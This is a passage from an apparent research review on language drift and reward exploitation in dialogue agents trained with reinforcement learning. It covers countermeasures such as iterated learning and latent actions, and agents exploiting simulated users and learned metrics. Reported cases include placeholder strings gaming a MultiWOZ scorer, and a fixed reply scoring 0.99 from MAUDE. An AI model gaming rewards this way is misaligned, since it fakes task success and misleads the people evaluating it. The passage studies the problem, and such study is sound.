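The noisy-channel speaker succeeded in 86% of games with people and 83% with its trained partner. Its result with people was a statistically significant improvement on the captions-only speaker's 78%. The product-of-experts speaker did better with its partner (92%) than with people (81%). One possible reason for the difference, which the researchers did not test, is that the noisy-channel formula compares the caption with each picture separately. The product-of-experts formula combines the two pictures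 before scoring, which may allow more arbitrary signals.

Freezing the captioning model prevents reward training from damaging its grammar, but its captions can still contain factual mistakes, and a reranker can learn to use a mistaken caption as a signal. Even when Lazaridou and colleagues supplied only human-written captions, the agents developed private meanings for them during joint training.

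Reranking also depends on the frozen model drafting something useful. If each draft has a 1% chance of being suitable, a set of 20 has only an 18% chance of including a suitable one. Lazaridou and colleagues expect poor results with a general language model because its drafts may not suit the task.

### Training with a fixed listener

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the co-trained listener with one already trained to identify pictures from distinctive human captions, and they kept its parameters fixed.

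In tests with people, the speaker with a KL penalty improved from 0.69 to 0.75 and the product-of-experts speaker from 0.81 to 0.86. The noisy-channel speaker barely changed, and the multi-task speaker fell from 0.71 to 0.68. If each figure is again based on 400 human judgements, chance could produce differences nearly as large as these 5 or 6 point gains, so the evidence for a general benefit is modest.

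The fixed listener also predicted human performance less accurately once a speaker had trained with it. When the product-of-experts speaker had trained with another listener, it scored 0.81 with both the fixed listener and people. After training with the fixed listener, it scored 0.93 with that listener and 0.86 with people, so less than half of the improvement carried over to people.

### Rewards for grammar and for meaning

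Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, used translation to measure drift directly. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and another translates the English into German. Both first learn ordinary translation from TED talks. They then train together on photograph captions, with a human German translation as the target. The French-to-English agent's reward is the log probability that its partner gives to the correct German sentence:

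R = log p_B(German | English)

At the same time, the partner learns to predict the German. Neither agent trains on the English captions, so the researchers can use them to evaluate the agents' English messages. They measure the similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on the short word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. They also limit each English message to the length of the French sentence, because otherwise the agent tends to repeat words indefinitely.

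To discourage drift, Lee and colleagues add up to two terms to the reward:

R = log p_B(German | English) + β₁ · log p_LM(English) + β₂ · log p_G(image | English)

The β₁ term rewards messages to which a language model assigns high probability. In these results, the language model was trained on Wikipedia articles. The β₂ term rewards messages from which an image-retrieval model can identify the photograph, a form of visual grounding.

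| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the English-to-German agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, translation reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| With grounding reward | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| With language-model reward | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| With both extra rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Without the extra rewards, the agents' German improved while their English deteriorated. One English message about an old man in a black jacket began "a old teaching black watching" and ended by repeating the word "table", yet the partner correctly wrote "mann" in German. Another model came to use "punk" to mean "child", though no training text used the word that way. It wrote "punk" in 15 of the 35 captions where a person had written "child".

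The language-model reward restored grammar better than meaning. In a test on TED talk sentences, Lee and colleagues counted how often the agent produced a word that appeared in the human translation. For determiners such as "the", the rate rose from 57% to 72%. For nouns it was almost unchanged, at 38% and 39%, and for adjectives it fell from 32% to 21%. The grounding reward raised the rate to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives. They found no cases like "punk" in models that used both rewards.

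The choice of text for the language model mattered more than the images. A language model trained on photograph captions raised English BLEU to 25.05 without grounding. Adding the grounding reward raised it to 26.24, still slightly below the starting level. Grounding also works only for meanings that a picture can show. The reward could penalise calling a child a punk, but a photograph can't show whether "I agree" means that a negotiator accepts an offer.

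### Seeded iterated learning

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, make the agent repeatedly relearn its language from its own output, rather than comparing it with human text, an external model or a fixed partner as the methods above do. The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A learner who hears a limited number of examples picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones, so irregular features tend to disappear.

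In the translation game, the French-to-English agent is the sender and the English-to-German agent is the receiver. Starting from the pretrained pair, the procedure is:

1. Copy both agents. The copies are the teachers, and the originals are the students.
2. Train the two teachers together on the task for k₁ steps.
3. Have the teacher sender translate a set of French sentences into English, choosing the most probable word each time.
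4. Train the student sender to imitate those translations for only k₂ steps.
5. Hold the student sender fixed and train the student receiver to understand it for k₂′ steps.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated students.

Lu and colleagues set k₁, k₂ and k₂′ to 4,000, 200 and 300 steps. In a simpler game, intermediate values of k₁ worked best. When k₁ was too small, imitation kept interrupting the task learning, and when it was too large, the teacher had already drifted before the student copied it.

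They compared the procedure with supervised self-play, another name for the multi-task method, which adds a loss on human translations, weighted by α, to the task loss.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 29.39 | 15.68 |
| Both learn, no protection | 14.50 | 27.11 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 |
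| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 |

Seeded iterated learning gave the best German without lowering the English score. The imitation step seems to be responsible. After most rounds of imitation, a language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. When the researchers stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary joint training, the English soon deteriorated.

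The researchers also tried a KL penalty, which produced worse German and worse English than training without any protection against drift. The penalty is equivalent to a reward for probable text plus a reward for randomness, and they attribute the poor results to the second reward. Rewarding only probable text worked better, though the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning. However, their reference model was a general language model of captions, which had no access to the French sentence, so this is a weaker test of KL penalties than one that uses the original translator as the reference.

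Twenty-two people compared pairs of English translations. When they could see the French sentence, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from unprotected training in 88% of comparisons. They also preferred them to translations from supervised self-play (63%) and the original model (60%), but the samples were too small to establish either difference.

The imitation step does not favor English over an equally regular code. If a teacher consistently swapped "book" and "hat", the student could learn the swap as easily as the correct usage. The method therefore relies on starting from a model of English and correcting small deviations before they become regular. It also handles rare words badly. For example, its output for a photograph of a man climbing a rock wall was "a man that the datawall of the datad".

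The same team then combined the two methods in Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*. The teacher minimises

L_teacher = L_task + α · L_human

where L_human is the loss on human translations, and the student imitates the teacher as before. This addresses a problem that the earlier results had not revealed. After about 150,000 training steps, the English of supervised self-play suddenly collapsed. A larger α postponed the collapse but worsened the German. Seeded iterated learning avoided it, but its models gave human translations a lower probability.

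The combined method also avoided the collapse and gave the best English BLEU. It predicted human translations better than plain seeded iterated learning, but not as well as supervised self-play. The collapse came when the updates for the task and for human text began to point in opposite directions, which did not happen with the combined method. Lu and colleagues suspect that this conflict caused the collapse, but say the mechanism is unclear.

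### Learning actions instead of words

Zhao and colleagues separate what to say from how to say it. He and colleagues had done this for Craigslist bargaining with hand-defined dialogue acts, whereas here the model learns its own set of actions from human dialogues. A reply m to a history h has the probability

p(m | h) = Σ_z p(z | h) · p(m | z)

where z is a latent action, an internal code that summarises the reply. For negotiation, z consists of ten variables with 20 possible values each. The model first learns both factors by imitation. Reinforcement learning then changes only p(z | h), using

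∇J = E[ Σₜ Rₜ · ∇ log p(zₜ | hₜ) ]

The component that turns the latent variable z into words stays fixed. The policy also makes one choice per turn instead of one per word, so it is easier to tell which choice led to the reward.

The tests covered the item-division game and MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about services such as trains and hotels.

| Task and model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Result before | Result after |
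|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division game, words | 5.23 | 8.23 | 3.75 points | 7.61 points |
| Division game, latent actions | 5.35 | 6.14 | 2.65 points | 7.27 points |
| MultiWOZ, words | 3.98 | 17.11 | 61.0% success | 79.1% success |
| MultiWOZ, latent actions | 4.05 | 5.22 | 57.4% success | 79.2% success |

The latent-action models reached similar task results with much smaller increases in perplexity. On MultiWOZ, the word-level model learned to produce strings of placeholders for train numbers and dates, which satisfied the scoring program. This exploited a flaw in the reward rule. No simulated user was involved, because the test replays recorded conversations. The latent-action model's replies stayed readable, but their BLEU score against human replies fell from 19.1 to 12.8.

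In the division game, the number of different replies the latent-action model used rose from 58 to 202. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned varied strategies instead of exploiting a loophole. But the model earned its 7.27 points against the same simulator that had conceded to five repeated sentences, and one of its tactics was to insist on key items. The main experiments include no human opponents, so they can't show how much of the gain depends on that simulator.

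### Self-play with a pretrained language model

These experiments used small networks trained on narrow collections of text. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), Liao, Tomlin and Klein asked whether a large language model needs the same protection. They had GPT-3.5 play the item-division game against a copy of itself, with no KL penalty and, in the main experiments, no human dialogues. In each of ten rounds, the copies played 500 games, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dialogues with above-average scores. Both sides then used the updated model.

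A player who scores X points while the partner scores Y receives

R = X + λY

With λ = 0, each player tries to maximize only its own points. With λ = 1, both try to maximize their combined total, and with λ = −1, each tries to outscore the other.

Scores with people improved under the first two objectives. For λ = 0, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 with people. For λ = 1, it rose from 0.7 to 12.1 in self-play and from 4.6 to 11.6 with people, then began to decline before the tenth round. The human players earned 20 cents per point, which gave them a reason to bargain seriously.

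The strictly competitive models (λ = −1) learned to reach agreements in self-play but did not improve against GPT-4. Early checks suggested that they would routinely fail to agree with people, so the researchers did not run a full human test. The objective gives players little reason to agree, because any deal that gives one player a positive reward gives the other a negative one, and refusing gives both zero.

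Most of the improvement came from completing the game correctly. Before training, GPT-3.5 often invented items or submitted impossible proposals, and only 13.3% of its λ = 0 games with people ended in a deal. After ten rounds, 76.5% did. Scores in completed games with people did not rise over training. Self-play can therefore teach a language model to follow the rules without making it unintelligible, but the study provides little evidence about whether it can teach bargaining.

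Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for a model to overfit to its partner, or that larger language models are more robust. The training method may also help, because imitating successful dialogues resembles the student's step in seeded iterated learning and never pushes the model towards text it would not have written itself.

One of their additional experiments shows that such training can still go wrong. They first fine-tuned a model on games played by GPT-4 and then continued with self-play. Between the second and third rounds, the λ = 0 score with people fell from 5.8 to 3.6. The self-play score would not have revealed this decline, since it barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.6.

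This work revises the earlier view that agents must keep training on human dialogues to remain understandable. But Sullivan and Koller still found drift in language models' reasoning traces in 2026, and their theorem about supervised training is an argument for keeping some supervised updates.

### Good English and a partner that gives in

None of these methods makes the training partner concede less readily. A reranker can select a polite, grammatical demand each time, and a latent-action policy can express the same demand in 200 ways. He et al.'s utility-seeking bargainer took all its wording from human dialogues but still seldom reached a deal with people.

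A KL penalty can discourage insistence, but only because it discourages every unusual choice. In the invented negotiation described earlier, always insisting earned 9.7 points with the simulator and compromise earned 6. If the reference model insists on one turn in a hundred, always insisting produces a KL divergence of about 15 over an average conversation. With β = 0.1, insistence still scores higher than compromise after the penalty, at about 8.2. With β = 0.3, it scores about 5.2, which is less than compromise. The stronger penalty would equally discourage a useful habit that is rare in the reference model, such as asking what the other side values.

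Supervised updates have a similar weakness. They train the policy on recorded negotiations between people, who seldom faced an opponent that would agree to almost anything. Training against a partner that holds out for its own points, like the selfish one in Chawla and colleagues' experiment, addresses this weakness directly.

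## Exploiting language models that play the user

In most recent work, the simulated user is a general-purpose language model instructed to play a person. Its developers trained it to be a helpful assistant, and it tends to be helpful as a user too. It answers questions fully, words its requests clearly and rarely loses patience.

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measured how much easier this can make an agent's work. It tested one GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which the agent talks to a user and changes records in a database. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people, and between 82.4% and 84.4% with three leading commercial models playing the user. With two small Qwen models that had no special training as users, it completed only 48% or 49%.

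The agent didn't learn from any of these users, so the gap of about 20 points shows only that the commercial models were easier to work with. The best evidence that agents learn to exploit such users concerns predictable replies. Researchers have also seen simulated users agree too readily, give away their goals and end conversations too soon, but the evidence that agents learned to exploit these behaviors is weaker.

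### Predictable replies

Temperature, the setting that Ha and Schmidhuber varied in their imitated game, also controls how predictable a language model's replies are. A word with probability p(w) at a temperature of 1 has, at temperature T, the probability

p_T(w) = p(w)^(1/T) / Σᵥ p(v)^(1/T)

Suppose three words have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.1, the first word's probability rises to 99.4%. A simulated user at this setting replies in almost the same way whenever a situation recurs, and an agent can learn to count on that reply.

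Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested in *LOGIGEN* whether an agent exploits a language model that plays the user. LOGIGEN, a system from Baidu and Tsinghua University, generates practice tasks for agents that use software tools. Each task has a set of business rules, a database that enforces them and a description of what the simulated user wants. In one example, employees book business trips, and any flight over $1,000 needs a manager's approval.

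The reward depends on the database. The distance between two states of the database, a and b, is the number of rows that appear in one but not the other:

DIFF(a, b) = Σₖ | rowsₖ(a) △ rowsₖ(b) |

Here k runs over the tables, and △ selects the rows that only one of the two states contains. The agent succeeds if the final distance from the target state is 0. Its progress after turn t is

Pₜ = 1 − DIFF(sₜ, s_target) / DIFF(s_origin, s_target)

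with a minimum of 0. Suppose a task requires one new booking and one change to an existing record. The initial distance is 3, because the missing booking counts once and the record counts twice, in its old and new versions. Adding the booking raises Pₜ from 0 to 1/3. In the main training method, a turn that lowers Pₜ or breaks a rule reduces the credit for that turn, even if the conversation eventually succeeds.

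The final check covers only the database, so the agent gains nothing by convincing the simulated user that the job is done. But the agent still needs the user to explain what to book and, under the rules in the travel example, to say yes before it changes a record.

To study exploitation, Zeng and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of the tasks, without first fine-tuning it on example conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, at a temperature of 0.1 in one condition and 1.0 in the other. They then used τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench that adds telephone support, to test the agents at successive stages of training. Either DeepSeek-V3.2 or GPT-4.1 played the user in these tests.

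The agent trained at low temperature earned more training reward, and earned it sooner, than the agent trained at a temperature of 1.0. Its test scores with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high throughout, but its scores with GPT-4.1 rose and then declined. On retail tasks, its GPT-4.1 scores peaked around steps 600 to 700 before falling sharply. The GPT-4.1 scores of the agent trained at 1.0 stayed level or improved, and they eventually overtook those of the low-temperature agent.

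### What the falling score means

The low-temperature agent's score stayed steady with DeepSeek-V3.2, which rules out a general collapse. Something the agent learned late in training worked with the familiar simulated user but not with another. Zeng and colleagues believe it had found phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from the simulator.

That is their interpretation of the curves, and they quote no conversation that shows it. The agent might instead have received no hints, but adapted so closely to the way DeepSeek-V3.2 words a request that it handled other wording badly. Counting the details the simulator volunteered early and late in training could distinguish the two explanations, because the count should rise if the agent learned to draw out hints.

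No people took part, and GPT-4.1 is also a prompted language model, so a steady score with it doesn't rule out that the policy exploits quirks the two models share, such as a readiness to agree. The account of the experiment also doesn't mention repeat runs, so it's unclear how much the point of decline would vary from run to run.

This finding affects how to interpret the paper's main result. On τ²-bench, LOGIGEN training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 40.7% to 79.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and that test, while many of the competing systems were tested with GPT-4.1 as the user. The main training used a temperature of 1.0, which was the safer setting in the smaller experiment, but the 79.5% score still doesn't show how well the model performs with a simulated user it didn't train with.

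Raising the temperature is easy, but a model that almost never plays an angry customer will still almost never do so at a temperature of 1.0. Zeng and colleagues call the change an initial step and suggest using several models as users, varying the personas, and including users who interrupt.

### Simulated users that know the answer

Developers usually write a simulated user's goal into its prompt, and some add the correct answer. Wang and colleagues included the answer in two kinds of task. In one, the agent helps a user revise an article, and the reward is the BLEU similarity between the agent's final version and a reference document. In the other, the agent tutors a student through a mathematics problem, and the reward is 1 if the agent's final answer is right. The simulated user's prompt contains the reference document or the solution so that the user's corrections stay consistent with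 the target.

If the simulator quotes a sentence from the reference document, the agent can raise its BLEU score by copying it. The prompt tells the simulator to be vague at first and to avoid copying the target, but a model may not follow these instructions.

In one of the published test conversations, a simulated student asks for a sum whose correct value is 10/9. The untrained tutor wrongly treats the last term as undefined. The student replies that the term is valid and equals 1/9, which is the value the tutor is missing. The student had the solution in its prompt, though a real student might object in the same way. The tutor still fails to give the correct total.

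Wang and colleagues trained agents from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. In one condition, a prompted 7-billion-parameter Qwen model played the user. In another, the same Qwen model played the user after fine-tuning on example conversations, which the researchers call calibration. They also trained an agent on recorded conversations, without a simulator. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, played the user in all the tests.

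| Agent's training | Editing, BLEU | Editing, thousands of tokens | Mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 2.47 | 82.3% |
| Recorded conversations | 33.8 | 3.09 | 85.0% |
| Prompted simulator | 26.1 | 4.00 | 89.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 34.6 | 2.27 | 91.5% |

Training with the prompted simulator made the agent worse at editing than it had been with no training, even though BLEU was the reward. It also made the agent's text much longer. The agent could have learned to exploit the simulator, or the training run could have gone wrong for some other reason. The table doesn't include scores with the training simulator, which would distinguish the two explanations.

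Wang and colleagues blame exploitation of two faults in the prompted simulator, which blindly accepts bad work and leaks the correct answer. They don't report how often either happens. The first explanation is also doubtful because the agent's reward depends on the BLEU score, which rises when the simulator leaks the correct sentence but not when it approves a bad edit.

The mathematics results also count against a simple story of exploitation. The agent trained with the prompted simulator improved by 7 points, and its score differed from that of the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator by no more than the variation between runs.

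The paper describes the calibration as learning from real human interactions, but its appendix says that Qwen3-235B played the user in the example conversations (1,860 for mathematics and 16,028 for editing). The same model played the user in the tests and judged the mathematics answers. The best-scoring agent had therefore practised with an imitation of the model that played the user in its tests. The experiment shows that this kind of practice helps, but it provides no evidence about people.

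### Why a hidden goal is easy to extract

An invented example shows how much a leaked goal can increase a system's reward. A system recommends films from a catalogue of 1,000, and the simulated viewer's prompt names the one film that counts as a success. If the viewer answers only yes or no, the system needs about ten well-chosen questions, since log₂ 1,000 is roughly 10. If the system instead asks the viewer to describe the perfect film, and the simulator describes the film in its prompt, one question may be enough. With a penalty of 0.1 points per turn, as in the database system described earlier, saving nine turns avoids 0.9 points in penalties.

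Asking for a description would help with real users too, but those who haven't decided what to watch have no title to describe. The policy would learn to rely on detailed answers and would get little practice at helping someone choose.

One precaution is to withhold the answer from the simulator, as LOGIGEN does by never showing its simulated users the target database. A program writes each user's description from the user's side of an earlier conversation and strips out tool names, record numbers and other clues about procedure. The simulator can still reveal everything the user wants at once, but not the solution. Without the answer, it also can't check whether the agent's work is correct, which Wang and colleagues wanted their simulator to do.

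In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) use a similar precaution when training a simulator. They give it an abstract summary of its goal and keep the detailed version for the model that scores it. Otherwise, the simulator could score well by paraphrasing its instructions. They list word-for-word repetition of the goal among the common errors of simulators fine-tuned on chat logs, so the problem isn't limited to prompted models.

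### Ending the conversation

A simulated user may produce its stop signal at the wrong time. In an example from Gul and colleagues, UserLM-8B, a simulator fine-tuned on chat logs, ends a conversation before stating all its requirements, while the prompted GPT-5.6 Sol stays on task but writes unusually polished and exhaustive messages. Early stopping may therefore be more of a problem with simulators that imitate people. Some real users do give up halfway, and Phan and colleagues want simulators to reproduce realistic behaviours such as abandoning an unresolved request.

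Whether an agent can benefit from an early ending depends on the reward. In LOGIGEN, a conversation that stops too soon leaves the database in the wrong state, so the agent fails even if it made no mistakes. This makes the reward noisier but doesn't encourage the agent to get the user to end the conversation early.

The incentive changes when the ending itself brings credit. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, give an agent credit for the simulated user's next reaction as well as for the final result. The reaction counts as +1 if the user confirms something, supplies requested information or closes the conversation. It counts as −1 if the user asks for clarification, challenges a proposal or has a change of mind. The credit for a turn is

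A = A_outcome + λ · A_reaction

Each term compares a conversation with others on the same task, and the reaction term compares reactions at the same turn. The researchers kept the weight λ at or below 0.5 to limit the risk that the agent exploits the simulator's biases.

Suppose the agent attempts a task four times. The simulated user confirms in two attempts and objects in the other two, so A_reaction is +1 or −1. If two of the four attempts succeed, A_outcome is also +1 or −1. With λ at 0.5, a failed attempt in which the user confirmed gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the update still discourages it. The cap protects least on tasks that the agent can't yet solve. If all four attempts fail, A_outcome is zero for each of them, so a failed attempt in which the user confirmed gets +0.5, and the update reinforces whatever made the user agree.

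The method raised the average success rate of a model with 8 billion parameters from 34.7% to 40.6% on nine sets of customer-service tasks. A program checked success from the final state. In a smaller test, replacing the simulated user's reactions with random ones removed the gain, so the reactions carried useful information. The results show no sign that the agent learned to seek agreement for its own sake.

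A stop signal can also leak an answer. In the mathematics tasks of Wang and colleagues, the simulated student knows the solution and may end the conversation once the tutor has given it. A tutor could therefore keep guessing until the student leaves. If each guess had an independent 25% chance of being right, seven rounds would give it a success rate of

1 − 0.75⁷ ≈ 87%

A student who didn't know the solution couldn't confirm a lucky guess this way. The published examples don't show an agent doing this, but the reward would permit it.

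### Training the simulator on human messages

If exploitable quirks come from training a model to be an assistant, an obvious fix is to train it to be a user instead. Suh and colleagues tested this by training several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, varying only the simulator. One simulator was a prompted model, and another was the same model fine-tuned on the human side of WildChat conversations. In the main test, 283 people talked to the assistants and chose between them in pairs.

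People preferred the assistant trained with a prompted simulator to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance, even though its reward rose during training. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained one in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the assistant trained with the prompted simulator in 57.3%. The margins of error are about 4 points. Both assistants had the same judges during training, so a weakness in the judges alone can't explain why people preferred one to the other.

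The first assistant thus learned something that raised its reward but had no visible value to people. Suh and colleagues think the prompted simulator led it into conversations unlike those people have. The result only partly fits the definition of exploitation. If the assistant had learned habits that annoyed people, they should have preferred the untrained version, unless real improvements made up for the annoyance. Its training seems more wasted than harmful, unlike that of the stubborn negotiators, which left people with fewer deals.

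The researchers also tried to make prompted simulators more realistic without fine-tuning. They compared the resulting assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the next reply in each conversation, and other models check it against a list of requirements.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Wins against untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
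| Prompted | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Prompted, with a real user's first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Prompted, with a random persona | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on human messages | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real opening messages and personas, such as an impatient user who wants short answers, closed part of the gap. Using a larger prompted model helped little. With personas, a simulator with 32 billion parameters produced an assistant that won 63.3% of comparisons, compared with 60.0% when the simulator was a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. Enlarging the fine-tuned simulator from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the figure from 68.4% to 75.0%. A model that is a better assistant is apparently not much better at playing the user, but a larger model seems to learn more from human messages.

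WildBench and the fine-tuned simulator's training data come from the same collection of chats, although the individual conversations are different. This shared source may favour the simulator, but the tests with people and with unfamiliar simulators support the same conclusion. The assistants trained with prompted simulators did much worse when the fine-tuned one played the user, whereas the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator could handle prompted simulators that weren't used in its training.

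The advantage also depended on the task. Compared with the basic prompted simulator, the fine-tuned one raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. It made no significant difference in mathematics and coding, where tasks often have one correct answer, so the result depends less on how the assistant responds to the user.

### MIMESIS

Phan and colleagues, at Meta, went further and trained a simulator to be difficult in the ways that people are. Writing such behaviour into a prompt has a drawback. They cite earlier work in which hand-written instructions made models exaggerate a trait, by an amount that varied from model to model. Their simulator, MIMESIS, exists in versions with 4 and 9 billion parameters and learned in three stages:

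1. It learned to predict the next human message from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections of conversations.
2. It trained on 2,155 conversations in which users had also recorded why they wrote each message and what they thought of the replies. From these it learned to write a private thought before each message.
3. It practised 24 tasks through reinforcement learning. In one of them, it played a customer who had to display one of 13 behaviours found in the recorded conversations.

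The most common of these behaviours was judging a reply by a standard that the user had never mentioned. Others include adding requirements once the work is under way, refusing to answer a clarifying question and contradicting an earlier statement. For the customer task, the reward is

r = (2e + 1.5p + n + 0.5c) / 5

where e is how clearly the behaviour appears, p is whether it comes at a suitable moment, n is how natural it sounds and c is whether the customer stays consistent with the facts of the scenario. The program halves the reward if the simulator describes the behaviour instead of acting it out. Consistency carries only a tenth of the weight. A customer who got the facts wrong could still earn 0.9 out of 1, and Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a high reward doesn't guarantee a faithful scenario.

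They then trained one agent with a frozen MIMESIS as the user and another in the same way with GPT-5.5. They tested both agents on eight kinds of task, three of which were new to the agents, with nine simulated users that neither agent had trained with. The table gives the average scores with four of these users and with all nine.

| Agent's training | GPT-5.6 as user | Claude Opus 5 as user | Gemini 3.8 Flash as user | Ditto-8B (a trained simulator) as user | All nine users |
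|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With GPT-5.5 | 26.85 | 25.75 | 26.33 | 27.59 | 26.10 |
| With MIMESIS | 31.10 | 27.21 | 30.88 | 29.76 | 29.54 |
| With MIMESIS and coaching | 32.39 | 29.78 | 31.09 | 32.08 | 31.09 |

The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine simulated users. Five of them were prompted commercial or general-purpose models, so the agent hadn't simply adapted to users that resembled its own simulator. Training with a difficult user apparently also helps an agent with easy ones.

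These scores don't show that the other agent exploited GPT-5.5. It may just have learned less from a simulated user that made the tasks easy. Its score with GPT-5.6, a later model from the same company, was close to its average, whereas an agent that relied on GPT-5.5's habits might do unusually well there. The table also omits its score with GPT-5.5 itself. Because language models played all nine users, the comparison doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

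The coaching in the last row is a second source of feedback. After each conversation, another model reads MIMESIS's private thoughts and its next message, and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gives more weight to the words in the agent's reply that become more probable when the agent is also given the note. The trained agent receives only the public conversation. Private thoughts could in principle teach an agent which replies one simulator tends to favor, but this agent also improved with every unfamiliar user.

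### Simulators that exploit their own reward

A simulator trained by reinforcement learning can find shortcuts just as an agent can. Gul and colleagues wanted one that would state its whole goal and still sound like a person. They multiplied a basic quality check, worth 0 or 1, by the sum of three other rewards:

r = quality · (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Coverage is the share of the goal that the simulator has communicated. Termination is worth 0.2 if the simulator stops after stating the whole goal, −0.2 if it stops earlier and 0 if it never stops. For naturalness, the simulator earns 1 point if a small network trained to tell human messages from simulated ones rates its messages as more likely to be human.

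When this network stayed fixed, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and holding shorter conversations. These changes raised its reward without making it more humanlike. The researchers then retrained the network every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations along with older ones, so each trick stopped working soon after it appeared.

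They call the resulting simulator UserLM-2.0. In their tests, 46.2% of its conversations communicated at least 80% of the goal, ended properly, passed the quality check and evaded at least one of three detectors of machine-written text. The figure for the best earlier simulator, the fine-tuned one from Suh and colleagues, was 14.1%. Training with that earlier simulator had nevertheless produced an assistant that people preferred, so a simulator can evidently fall well short of these standards and still be better for training an assistant than a prompted model.

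## Gaming a simulated user's rating

Most of the policies described so far were rewarded for an outcome, such as the items won in a negotiation or the final state of a database. An agreeable simulated user could make the outcome easier to reach, but the policy still had to reach it. When the simulated user also supplies the reward by rating the conversation, the policy only has to produce text that the rater scores highly, even if it gets nothing done.

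Let r_S(c) be the simulated rating of a conversation c, and r_H(c) the rating that a person would give it. The gap between a policy's average rating in simulation and with people has two parts:

J_S − J_H = ( E_S[ r_H(c) ] − E_H[ r_H(c) ] ) + E_S[ r_S(c) − r_H(c) ]

E_S is an average over conversations with the simulator, and E_H is an average over conversations with people. The first part of the gap comes from errors in how the simulated user replies, and the second from errors in how it rates. If a program computes the reward from the outcome, the two ratings are identical and the second part is zero. If the opening messages are realistic and the policy writes only one reply, the first part is zero, so the whole gap comes from rating errors.

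### One reply for every conversation

Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, used reinforcement learning to search for errors in learned quality metrics, which are neural networks that read a conversation and a candidate reply and output a score. They trained the chatbot Blenderbot to maximise each metric's score on three collections of human dialogues. They ran the training ten times, each for 15 rounds of 500 updates, and examined the run with the highest score.

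The four metrics tested were USR, ATT, MAUDE, and BlenderLM. USR gives one score from a retrieval model, one from a language model that predicts missing words, and one that combines the two. ATT is a learned version of the Turing test, and BlenderLM scores replies with Blenderbot's language model.

The policies ended up giving one fixed reply to everything, copying parts of the conversation, or inserting copied words into a fixed template. On DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, the policy trained on MAUDE almost always wrote "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" In one test conversation, a Mr Zhang reports that he discussed a question with his superior at a meeting, and MAUDE scored the reply about the car 0.99 out of 1.

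The table shows average scores on DailyDialog. The last column gives each metric's rank correlation with human ratings of ordinary replies.

| Metric | Learned habit | Score for learned habit | Score for human replies | Score for copying the conversation | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUDE | Fixed reply | 0.985 | 0.898 | 0.921 | 0.21 |
| ATT | Fixed reply | 0.435 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | 0.15 |
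| BlenderLM | Fixed reply | 0.239 | 0.183 | 0.233 | 0.20 |
| USR, missing words | Fixed reply | 0.505 | 0.409 | 0.811 | 0.14 |
| USR, retrieval | Copying | 0.998 | 0.928 | 0.998 | 0.56 |
| USR, combined | Template | 7.09 | 7.90 | 9.43 | 0.56 |

MAUDE's maximum is 1, so a policy that adapted its reply to each conversation could gain at most 0.015 points over the fixed reply. The policy therefore has almost no incentive to take account of what the other person wrote. The fixed reply did not outscore human replies on every dataset. On PersonaChat, a collection of conversations between people in assigned roles, the best fixed reply scored 0.933 and human replies scored 0.951.

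A metric's agreement with people on ordinary replies did little to protect it from gaming. The USR retrieval score had one of the two highest correlations with human ratings, yet it gave copied text an almost perfect score. The correlation covers only replies from existing chatbots and people, so it doesn't show how the metric scores other kinds of replies. Testing a simulator on recorded dialogues has the same limitation. Khalid and Lee (2022), in *Explaining Dialogue Evaluation Metrics using Adversarial Behavioral Analysis*, name differences in training methods and biases in the data among the main causes of problems with such metrics.

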